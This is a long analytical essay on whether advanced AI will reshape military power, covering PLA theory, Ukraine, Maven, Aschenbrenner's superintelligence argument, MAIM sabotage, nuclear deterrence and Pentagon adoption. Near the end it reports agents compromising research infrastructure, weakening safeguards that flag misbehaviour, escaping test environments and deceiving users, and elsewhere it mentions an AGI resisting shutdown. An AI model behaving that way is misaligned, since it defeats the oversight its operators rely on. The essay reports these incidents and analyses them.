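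Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed the military theory articles published in the PLA's official newspaper in 2023. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reports that 132 of about 370 articles discussed the military use of AI. Forty were about using AI to help commanders make decisions, 27 about unmanned weapons, 14 about influencing what people think and feel, and 10 about understanding the battlefield.

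Some writers expected AI to take over command in stages, first reminding commanders of similar battles in history, then writing whole operational plans, and finally directing the fighting. One argument was that AI had outscored most people on the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders. But exam questions have known answers, while commanders face an enemy trying to mislead them.

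PLA writers saw this problem themselves. They pointed out that intercepted messages and reconnaissance data lack the labels that many training methods need, and that an enemy will mix in false information. They also worried about weapons escaping control and about fighting that moves too fast for political leaders to stop. Some of their technical complaints, such as that ChatGPT could not take in new information, have become dated since 2023, but their concern about deception still applies.

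Takagi is skeptical because he thinks the PLA is betting on AI despite knowing its weaknesses. He attributes this to its theorists' belief that first-class armies design the next kind of war and second-class armies respond to it. He compares these theorists with Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought bombers alone could break an enemy's will. But Takagi also sees how the bet could succeed, and cites the German victory of 1940 as an example of an army winning by setting new rules.

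The German army had tested its ideas in years of exercises, so comparing the PLA with it needs care. Newspaper essays show that Chinese officers, like the German officers, are thinking before the equipment is ready, but the American generals who designed the Pentomic Division did that too. A record of exercises in which AI failed and commanders changed their plans as a result would distinguish the PLA from those generals.

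### What AI made easier

The best evidence that AI can reduce the need for training is that Ukrainian drone pilots using AI guidance match experts after half an hour. LeMay needed years to bring Strategic Air Command's crews up to standard. AI guidance puts part of the skill in software, which an army can copy onto every drone it builds. GenAI.mil reached half of its intended users within months, although changing how people write reports is much easier than changing how they fight.

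But an enemy can copy software too. If the skill comes with the equipment, the first army to use it may lose its lead sooner than the blitzkrieg model implies. Iran, for example, did not have to build a frontier model to experiment with one. An attacker linked to the country used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

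The blitzkrieg model fits better when several organizations have to work together. Maven took most of a decade to become a system that much of the American military used in a war, and Ukraine needed a new military branch and a new industry to support its drones. The Iran war is a weak test of the model because the two sides were so unequal. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, and each has copied the other's equipment while reorganizing to use it.

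Faster targeting has also exposed problems with supply. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at using AI for tactical tasks but not at connecting it to supply and procurement for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Joshi similarly said of Ukraine that finding targets quickly does not deter anyone unless an army has enough weapons to keep hitting them week after week.

Buying autonomous weapons still depends on institutions that AI has barely changed. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Replicator program set out to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Horowitz, who helped lead the effort, said it took more than 40 briefings to Congress to shift about 0.05 percent of the defense budget to pay for them.

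## The argument that advanced AI will work like the bomb

Drone guidance and Maven helped armed forces do jobs they were already doing. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually mean a much more capable system that would invent weapons itself. They call it superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has four steps. First, AI takes over AI research and improves so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a huge difference in ability. Second, the leader uses the equivalent of a billion scientists, each smarter than any human, to do decades of military research in a few years. Third, robot factories build the weapons they design. Fourth, those weapons defeat any rival, including one with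 nuclear weapons. If any step takes too long, rivals have time to copy or counter the leader's advances, and the lead looks more like Britain's with the Dreadnought than America's with the atomic bomb in August 1945.

### The Gulf War comparison

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender, but the American-led coalition had about as many as Iraq, or fewer. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. With superintelligence, a century of military progress, from horses and trenches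 to stealth aircraft, might take less than ten years.

The Gulf War comparison shows how much a technological lead helps an army that has already fielded the technology. The coalition's crews had trained on tanks and aircraft delivered long before, and they spent months moving to Saudi Arabia before they attacked, but a superintelligence would start with designs. Stephen Biddle has argued that the losses were so one-sided because Iraqi troops prepared their defenses badly, which let the coalition's technology do far more damage than it otherwise could have. Aschenbrenner concedes that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but he still expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

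### Wonder weapons

A single invention might make much of this fielding unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. His example was software so good at finding and exploiting flaws that a first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million top programmers at the touch of a button.

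Cyber operations are a sensible place to look for such a weapon, because software needs no factory and many of its targets are already online. Claude Mythos came closer to being one than any earlier model, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it to disable a country's defenses. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that cyber operations are the field where AGI would most plausibly outdo people. But he points out that Russia has not shut Ukraine down, despite having every reason to use all its cyber weapons against it. Defenders also air-gap some critical systems, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks, and Weisiger thinks even an AGI would have no reliable way around this.

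Mitre presented the wonder weapon as a possibility, and it was only the first of his five problems. The second was a broader shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. In discussing that shift, he cited Horowitz's book for the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. His testimony includes both the nuclear model and its main rival.

### Can a lead of a few months decide anything?

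American and Chinese AI developers seem to be only months apart. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). No power would then hold a lead for long enough to reshape the world order.

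Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that today's gap is a poor guide to a time when AI does all the research. They call this stage an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without waiting for people. Suppose it made research twelve times as fast. A developer that started three months before its rival would finish work that used to take three years before the rival began. Even if the rival then worked just as fast, it would stay three years' worth of work behind, so a three-month gap would matter much more than it did before.

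The example assumes that all parts of research speed up together. Experiments need computers as well as ideas, and the supply of chips doesn't grow twelvefold just because the number of ideas does. The leader might also hit a problem that takes months to solve, and the rival could then catch up.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's argument also depends on the speed of the recursion. It has to be fast enough to leave rivals far behind but slow enough for spies to notice, because Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to be able to interrupt it. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that it might take days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years. That would give rivals time to react, but if the recursion took years, rivals might also have time to start their own.

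### From a design to a working force

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, points out in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that even if an AGI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight superbly, somebody would still have to build factories, arrange production and make thousands of small decisions about how units would use the drones. The people making those decisions want different things and have information they do not share. He thinks more intelligence would help only so much with this, because some of the difficulty is mathematical. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy even a short list of modest requirements.

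Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the work. He imagines robot factories that multiply, economic growth of tens of percent a year, and billions of drones. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that the leader's main advantage would be how quickly it could develop and field one breakthrough after another, more than any particular weapon. A country that had automated its whole arms industry might well escape many of the delays Fearon describes. But ordinary factories would have to make the first robots, and human officials would have to approve them.

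Weisiger's objection applies even after the weapons arrive. An intelligent enemy tries to be unpredictable. If an attacker chooses between two mountain passes by a secret coin toss, even a defender of unlimited intelligence who can hold only one pass will guard the wrong one half the time. Weisiger also points out that the German attack of 1940 was a gamble that quicker Allied generals could have turned into a disaster. An AGI could at best have told the Germans that it was the best gamble available. An AGI that was new to war might also have blind spots that the enemy would search for and exploit.

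The other limit he describes is supply. In a war between strong armies, any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and nothing survives for long under modern firepower. An army built around AGI would need a steady flow of replacements, so it could fight no faster than its factories could produce them.

These arguments are strongest when the two sides are roughly equal. A defender with enough troops for both passes does not have to guess which one to defend, and in Aschenbrenner's scenario the side leading in AI would have far more of everything. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between forces that use it well in conventional war and forces that do not.

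### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires superintelligence to beat countries that do, because a rival that can still destroy the leading country's cities is too dangerous to conquer. Fearon notes that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, which is close to Schelling's account of Berlin.

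To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or intercept them all in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sneak up on missiles and sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival had.

Fearon doubts that any leader could be confident in such an attack, because thousands of things would have to go right at once and nobody could rehearse it against the real enemy. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is still only about 90 percent, and one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. This calculation assumes that the attacker's success against one submarine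 doesn't affect its chances against the others. But a new sensor that found one might find them all, and a hidden fault in that sensor could let them all escape.

Missile defense has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones. The defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of them, but if all had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through.

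Fearon also goes through ways in which a nuclear state could respond, even if it had no AGI of its own.

| What AGI might make possible | How the threatened state could respond |
|---|---|
| Breaking into nuclear command systems | Cut them off from outside networks; use printed tables of random codes |
| Tracking submarines in the open ocean | Move some to large lakes, such as Baikal or Superior |
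| Near-perfect missile defense | Build decoys and missiles that change course, or smuggle in bombs beforehand |
| Brainwashing or blackmailing national leaders | Fearon has no answer |

He gives the last possibility little weight. If AGI could do anything physics allows, he says, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

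The best reply to Fearon is that every response in the table takes time. Strategic Air Command's ground alert alone took three and a half years. A country leading in AI that could invent and build a new way of finding submarines every few months might attack before its rival had countered the last one. Lieber and Press have shown that an arsenal can become vulnerable without its owner intending it. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces and that restoring them would be costly and dangerous. But the attacker would also have to spread sensors across oceans and build weapons for every target, which is slower than moving a few submarines.

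Fearon is more convincing about countries that already have submarines and mobile missiles than about those with small or badly protected arsenals, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might still decide wars over places that a nuclear power would not risk its own cities to defend. Fearon thinks, for example, that AGI could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of a war. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

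Weisiger adds that a state can defeat an enemy and still not get what it wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted. He doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, which supports his view.

### Sabotage before the finish line

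In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of dominance as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project as it approached superintelligence. The sabotage would begin in secret, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centers. Since each side could do this to the other, they expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state threatens to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to strike back after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

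For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American crash program. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would alarm China and provoke the attacks it was supposed to make unnecessary. General Groves could build the Manhattan Project's plants in secret and out of reach of enemy bombers, but large AI data centers give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

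Horowitz doubts that a government would start a war over AGI. In the 2025 interview with Schneider, he listed three things that its leaders would have to believe:

- AGI is a finish line, and whoever crosses it gains a sudden jump in power.
- Second place is worthless, because the winner's new abilities cancel out everything its rivals have.
- Progress is visible enough for the attacker to know what to hit and when.

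Horowitz thinks all three may well be wrong. AI may keep improving with no single moment at which it becomes AGI, and a government with even slight doubts would probably rather try to catch up than attack a nuclear power without warning. Jordan Schneider agreed with him about the finish line and visibility, but thought rivals might turn to assassination and hacking, as Israel did against Iran's nuclear program. Horowitz replied that AI companies probably face cyberattacks every day already, and that destructive ones are hard to carry out. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a rare success.

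Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would itself be a recognizable threshold, and that a threat can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also report a harder objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who argue that a government that stops its project under threat loses about as much as it would if it carried on and the saboteurs succeeded, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make racing slower and more expensive, because the racer would have to spend money on protection.

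Such protection could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best if AI companies stay fairly easy to attack. Aschenbrenner wants them to be well secured, because he expects China to steal American research otherwise.

The early nuclear age gives limited support to the sabotage argument. Stalin's spies copied the American bomb, and there is no sign that they tried to stop the project. Truman's government rejected preventive war. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks that China might likewise prefer to let the Americans go first, steal what it could, and use the technology better than they did. If so, its leaders would have little reason to sabotage American companies.

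### Fear of a weapon that may not exist

Mueller mainly argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. If Chinese leaders thought that an American company was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack to prevent it, even if Fearon was right and no such weapon was possible. Mueller compares their position to Japan's in 1941, when desperate leaders started a war that ended in disaster. Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival's superintelligence is months away would have a reason to hurry, unlike American officials in 1949, who had a reason to wait because they wrongly believed that the Soviet bomb was years away.

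He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He does not expect the advice to have much effect, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate, and more people listen to them than to the government. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead is driving a dangerous race. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, as it did with its nuclear forces in the Cold War.

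Mueller does not think war is likely, because governments deter one another most of the time and leaders are usually reluctant to take risks they know are large. He worries more about small, deniable attacks that escalate. Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening essay in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time would be a long period in which nobody knew how close anyone else was, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that racing makes companies careless about safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and competitors in a hurry have strong reasons to keep secrets.

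### No Trinity test

The American government learned that its bomb worked on the morning of the Trinity test, and later learned from fallout over the Pacific that the Soviet bomb worked too. AI has no equivalent test. Horowitz expects people to still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI has arrived, because they tend to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. A leading state might not know that it had a decisive advantage, and a rival might panic over a model that gave no state such an advantage.

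A trained model is also much easier to steal than a bomb. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in a computer file. Klaus Fuchs could pass on only a design, but a spy who copied the weights would have the finished product. The thief would still need many computers to run it, but Aschenbrenner fears that China could then begin its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the United States.

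### Who owns it?

The US government built the atomic bomb, but as Mitre pointed out, it is not developing advanced AI. Private companies are, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how much trouble that can cause.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to DW, it was then the only AI company with clearance for confidential military work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company wanted to rule out the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, rejected any limits set by a private contractor. The dispute broke out in February, the month the war with Iran began. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic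 a supply-chain risk, which stopped defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled against it in August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the department. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's presence in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

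Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and by June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the rest of the classified work would soon move too.

The government could not make Anthropic drop its conditions, but Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's systems. General Groves never had to bargain with Los Alamos over which targets were acceptable. But he also had nowhere else to get a bomb, whereas the Pentagon could replace Claude within months. If Claude had given the United States anything like an atomic monopoly, the Pentagon could hardly have given it up during a war. The only company with superintelligence would be in a much stronger position. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders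 may doubt whether Washington could control an American company's AGI.

### A weapon with aims of its own

Government lawyers argued at a hearing in the San Francisco case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A superintelligence would be even harder for its owner to evaluate. An atomic bomb can go off by accident but does not pursue goals, whereas Mitre's fourth problem is an AGI that acts on its own in ways its designers did not intend and perhaps resists being turned off.

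The danger would be greatest during the recursion that is supposed to create the decisive lead, because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, AI systems would then be designing their successors with very little human oversight. Even a country's allies would have reason for alarm, since they too would be threatened if it lost control of its AI. This strengthens the case for sabotage, because a rival might want to stop the project whether it expected the country to gain a decisive lead or to lose control.

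Aschenbrenner also takes the problem seriously, and it is one of his reasons for wanting a long lead. He thinks the leading country might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its own systems. He expects that a country with a lead of only two months would almost certainly continue without pausing.

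## The argument that organization will decide, as with tanks and radar

Aschenbrenner considers a two-month lead too short for a country to pause and check its AI. It would also leave very little time to teach an army to use it. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that a technical breakthrough is not the same as government adoption, and he worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while their government lags in using it. He blames old bureaucracies, the budget system and relations between the president and Congress. China might benefit from AI sooner even if it reaches the same abilities later.

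In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz separated technological innovations, such as better algorithms, from military innovations, which are major changes in how a force organizes and fights. In 2018 he thought military AI was not yet as far along as the first tanks were in 1916. Ukraine's drones and the Maven targeting system have since taken it well past that point. But *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) concludes that faster targeting in Iran did not change how the United States fights.

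How much an armed force must reorganize depends on how it uses the technology. According to Horowitz, an air force can have software watch for missile launches without upsetting anyone, but replacing expensive piloted fighters with swarms of cheap drones, each swarm under one person, would threaten the careers of the people who run the air force. He thinks the United States has the most to lose from such changes because it leads under the current system, as the Royal Navy did with battleships.

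Horowitz makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, which he says would give a first mover a substantial advantage. He described it as an algorithm that could write other algorithms and work in many fields without forgetting what it had learned. Current models already write software and work in many fields, but several companies reached that point within months of one another. So far, greater generality has not given any one country a substantial advantage.

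### When rivals have similar models

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute made a fuller version of this argument in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and the machines for making it are scarce and governments can block their sale. AI researchers publish their main ideas, and the chips are commercial products. He puts the best open-weight models three months behind the leaders, a smaller gap than the four to seven months AISI measured for cyberattacks. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, distillation helped DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, catch up quickly and cheaply.

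Dotterrer argues that if everyone can get a good model within months, the advantage goes to whoever puts it into service fastest. He calls adoption speed "the decisive variable".

But two countries with equally good models may have very different numbers of computers to run them on. By Dotterrer's figures, the largest American technology companies outspend their Chinese counterparts about five to one. He thinks this advantage is eroding, partly because in December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are the same generation as those in most of the world's largest clusters. China also has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States. Even so, a country that can run five times as many copies of a model has a material advantage that better organization may not overcome.

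*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests two measures. The first is how much AI output a country can produce at a given quality. The second is how long its government would need, after deciding to use the computers that produce this output for a national purpose, to put them to work on it. A country could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if private companies owned the computers and had no arrangements for an emergency.

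### Danzig's wired jaw

For the same paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and other experts. Many said the deciding factor would be whether armed forces could work AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, said that AI's military impact was "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process." Another expert thought that leaders had enough information about AI but did not believe it in their gut. Pruet and colleagues want leaders to be able to experiment and train with AI safely, much as German officers rehearsed with dummy tanks.

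These are the opinions of people who have spent years trying to change large organizations, and OpenAI gains if the Pentagon adopts AI faster. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, offers more specific evidence from the Army's physical fitness test. The Army began developing a new test in 2013, tried a six-event version in 2017, made it official in 2022, then started over and settled on another test in June 2025. Steckler expects changing how the Army fights to be harder.

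He also reports that, according to an intelligence official, image recognition raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. But after the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck only a few hundred targets a day, so something other than target processing must have limited the number of strikes.

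War may shorten the delays seen in peacetime. Within days of the Japanese attack, Major Bergquist in Hawaii got the staff he had been requesting for months. Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of the obstacles, but he warns that a new war might not last long enough for the armed forces to redesign their doctrine, units, training and supply lines.

It is also unclear which country adopts new technology better. Dotterrer cites the view that China's institutions are designed to move civilian technology quickly into military use. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that shortages push America's adversaries into more effective choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. A shortage can help, as it did the German army of the 1920s, which had no old tanks to use up. But China has not fought a recent war, so nobody knows whether fast procurement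 has made its forces better at fighting.

### Could AI do the organizing itself?

Capable AI might write training manuals and design filter rooms, which tanks and radar sets could not do. That would remove some of the delay that the blitzkrieg model depends on. In Hawaii in 1941, an AI system could have rewritten Bergquist's lost report, helped sort friendly aircraft from unknown ones and taught Lieutenant Tyler his duties before his first shift. But it could not have made a reluctant general give up the liaison officers who "couldn't be spared."

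*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026), by four American officers, examines how AI could help military staffs. Planners now spend hours manually adapting old operations orders to write new ones. With AI, they could combine data on intelligence, weather and unit readiness, compare several plans, and have the system play the enemy in a war game. Silver and colleagues think this could cut planning time from days to hours. The table extends their examples to other kinds of work.

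| Work | What AI could take over | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drafting orders, comparing plans, playing the enemy | Choose a plan and answer for the result |
| Software | Connecting systems and fixing faults | Approve the software for secret networks |
| Simulation | Running many versions of a battle | Check the assumptions against real forces |
| Training | Coaching individuals and answering questions | Practice together as units |
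| Production | Improving designs and schedules | Build factories and obtain parts |

AI has already made its own adoption easier in some places. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI website opened 54 days after the order to create it, and that its users build their own agents with tools that require little or no programming. AI has also provided the kind of support that a force struggling with new equipment needs most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams at the company used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

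But people need training to get good results from AI. Silver and colleagues describe a study in which below-average performers did 43 percent better with AI, and above-average ones 17 percent better, after learning to use it. Untrained people did worse when they applied AI to tasks beyond its abilities. Silver and colleagues blame decades of internet searching, which taught people to ask one question and give up if the answer disappoints them. An AI tutor might correct this habit, provided officers get time to practice and are rewarded for it.

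### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's researchers are probably among the most skilled users of AI agents, so a military headquarters should probably expect worse results than theirs. OpenAI's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Without human help, agents in October finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

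Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A headquarters might therefore let agents watch for changes well before it lets them connect its systems. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and very little of what agents produced in September was high-level planning.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task AI agents can finish four times out of five. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, and some of the tasks people assign may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap that large matters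 for staff work, where one step depends on another. An agent with an 80 percent chance of getting each of ten steps right will get all ten right about once in nine attempts, if the errors are independent and no one catches its mistakes.

Agents are weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a military exercise is a similar job, because the planner must work out what would reveal a weakness nobody has noticed. Choosing a doctrine is harder still, since only a war shows for certain whether the choice was right.

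These limits may not last. METR's own 2026 report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. An armed force that designed its headquarters around the agents of October 2026 would probably be assigning people work that agents could do a year or two later.

### Authority, trust and real exercises

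Some limits would remain even with more capable agents. American targeting doctrine requires staff to identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, want doctrine to spell out where AI may inform such decisions and to keep responsibility with the commander. A government could change these rules to let machines decide more, but that would be a political choice, not an automatic result of having a smarter model.

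Commanders also need reasons to trust a system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that in 2003 American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The batteries ran mostly automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. When the system's assumptions failed, the operators had no way to question what it showed them. A language model does many jobs and changes every few months, unlike the Patriot, which did one job and had been tested for decades.

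The Pentagon can do little such testing for AI. In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved greatly since then, but the department has no independent way to check. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds up adoption, because people avoid tools they don't trust. Britain's radar trials at Biggin Hill support this argument, since the air force had practiced interceptions for years before it had to rely on them.

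AI can run thousands of simulated battles, but people have to choose the assumptions. The Pentomic Division could have succeeded in simulations if its designers had assumed that nuclear war would stay small. A real exercise also shows what happens when crews are tired and equipment breaks, as LeMay's exercise over Dayton did.

Production is slower than planning or simulation. Steckler notes that the United States has no ready substitute for the Chinese components it would need to build autonomous drones in large numbers. The image-recognition models that fit on a drone also perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, because small aircraft can carry only limited computing equipment and battery power.

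### Agents that exceed their instructions

When Rommel switched off his radios in 1940, his superiors at least knew him and could judge his record. A commander who delegates to an AI agent has much less evidence for judging it. Copies of the same model in hundreds of headquarters might also all make the same mistake at once.

OpenAI has had trouble controlling agents internally. On July 20, 2026, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The next month, according to EconoTimes, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

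These agents had unusually wide access to computers, and a military could give its own agents much less. But restrictions can slow work. When OpenAI tightened its controls, training fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. A commander faces a similar choice, because an agent that must ask permission at every step is safer but saves less time. Enemies would add another danger, since CNAS (2026) warns that language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. It also warns that they have deceived their own users in demonstrations. Caution about delegating to agents is therefore sometimes justified, unlike the conservatism that kept the British army from using its tanks well.

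### Where tanks and radar are poor guides

The German army had about five years between forming its first panzer divisions and invading France, and its ideas about tanks stayed useful throughout. AI companies release better models every few months. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, nobody reported a wait of under six months. Teaching doctrine takes even longer than approving software, and a rule that staff must check every sentence an AI writes may suit one generation of models but waste time with the next.

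An army that can revise its methods every year may therefore do better than one that perfects a single method. But a military can also pursue speed instead of results. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

Comparing AI to tanks also assumes that the army controls its equipment. Guderian could insist on a radio in every armored vehicle, but the Pentagon rents its best AI models from companies and relies largely on those companies' tests. Its contracts often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons or sensors that must work without a connection.

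Radar is a better comparison here, because the RAF succeeded by having civilian scientists work beside its officers. The US Army has tried to train its own experts by sending officers to study AI and then returning them to the force. In December 2025 it created a formal career track for them. But private companies would gladly hire these officers, and Dotterrer, who was in the first group, writes that they have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, partly because their studies keep them from the jobs that promotion boards look for.

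AI could also change military power without changing fighting units much. Horowitz mentions materials that make aircraft harder to detect on radar, better batteries for laser weapons, and new ways to find submarines. An air force would not need a new doctrine to fly the same planes with a better coating.

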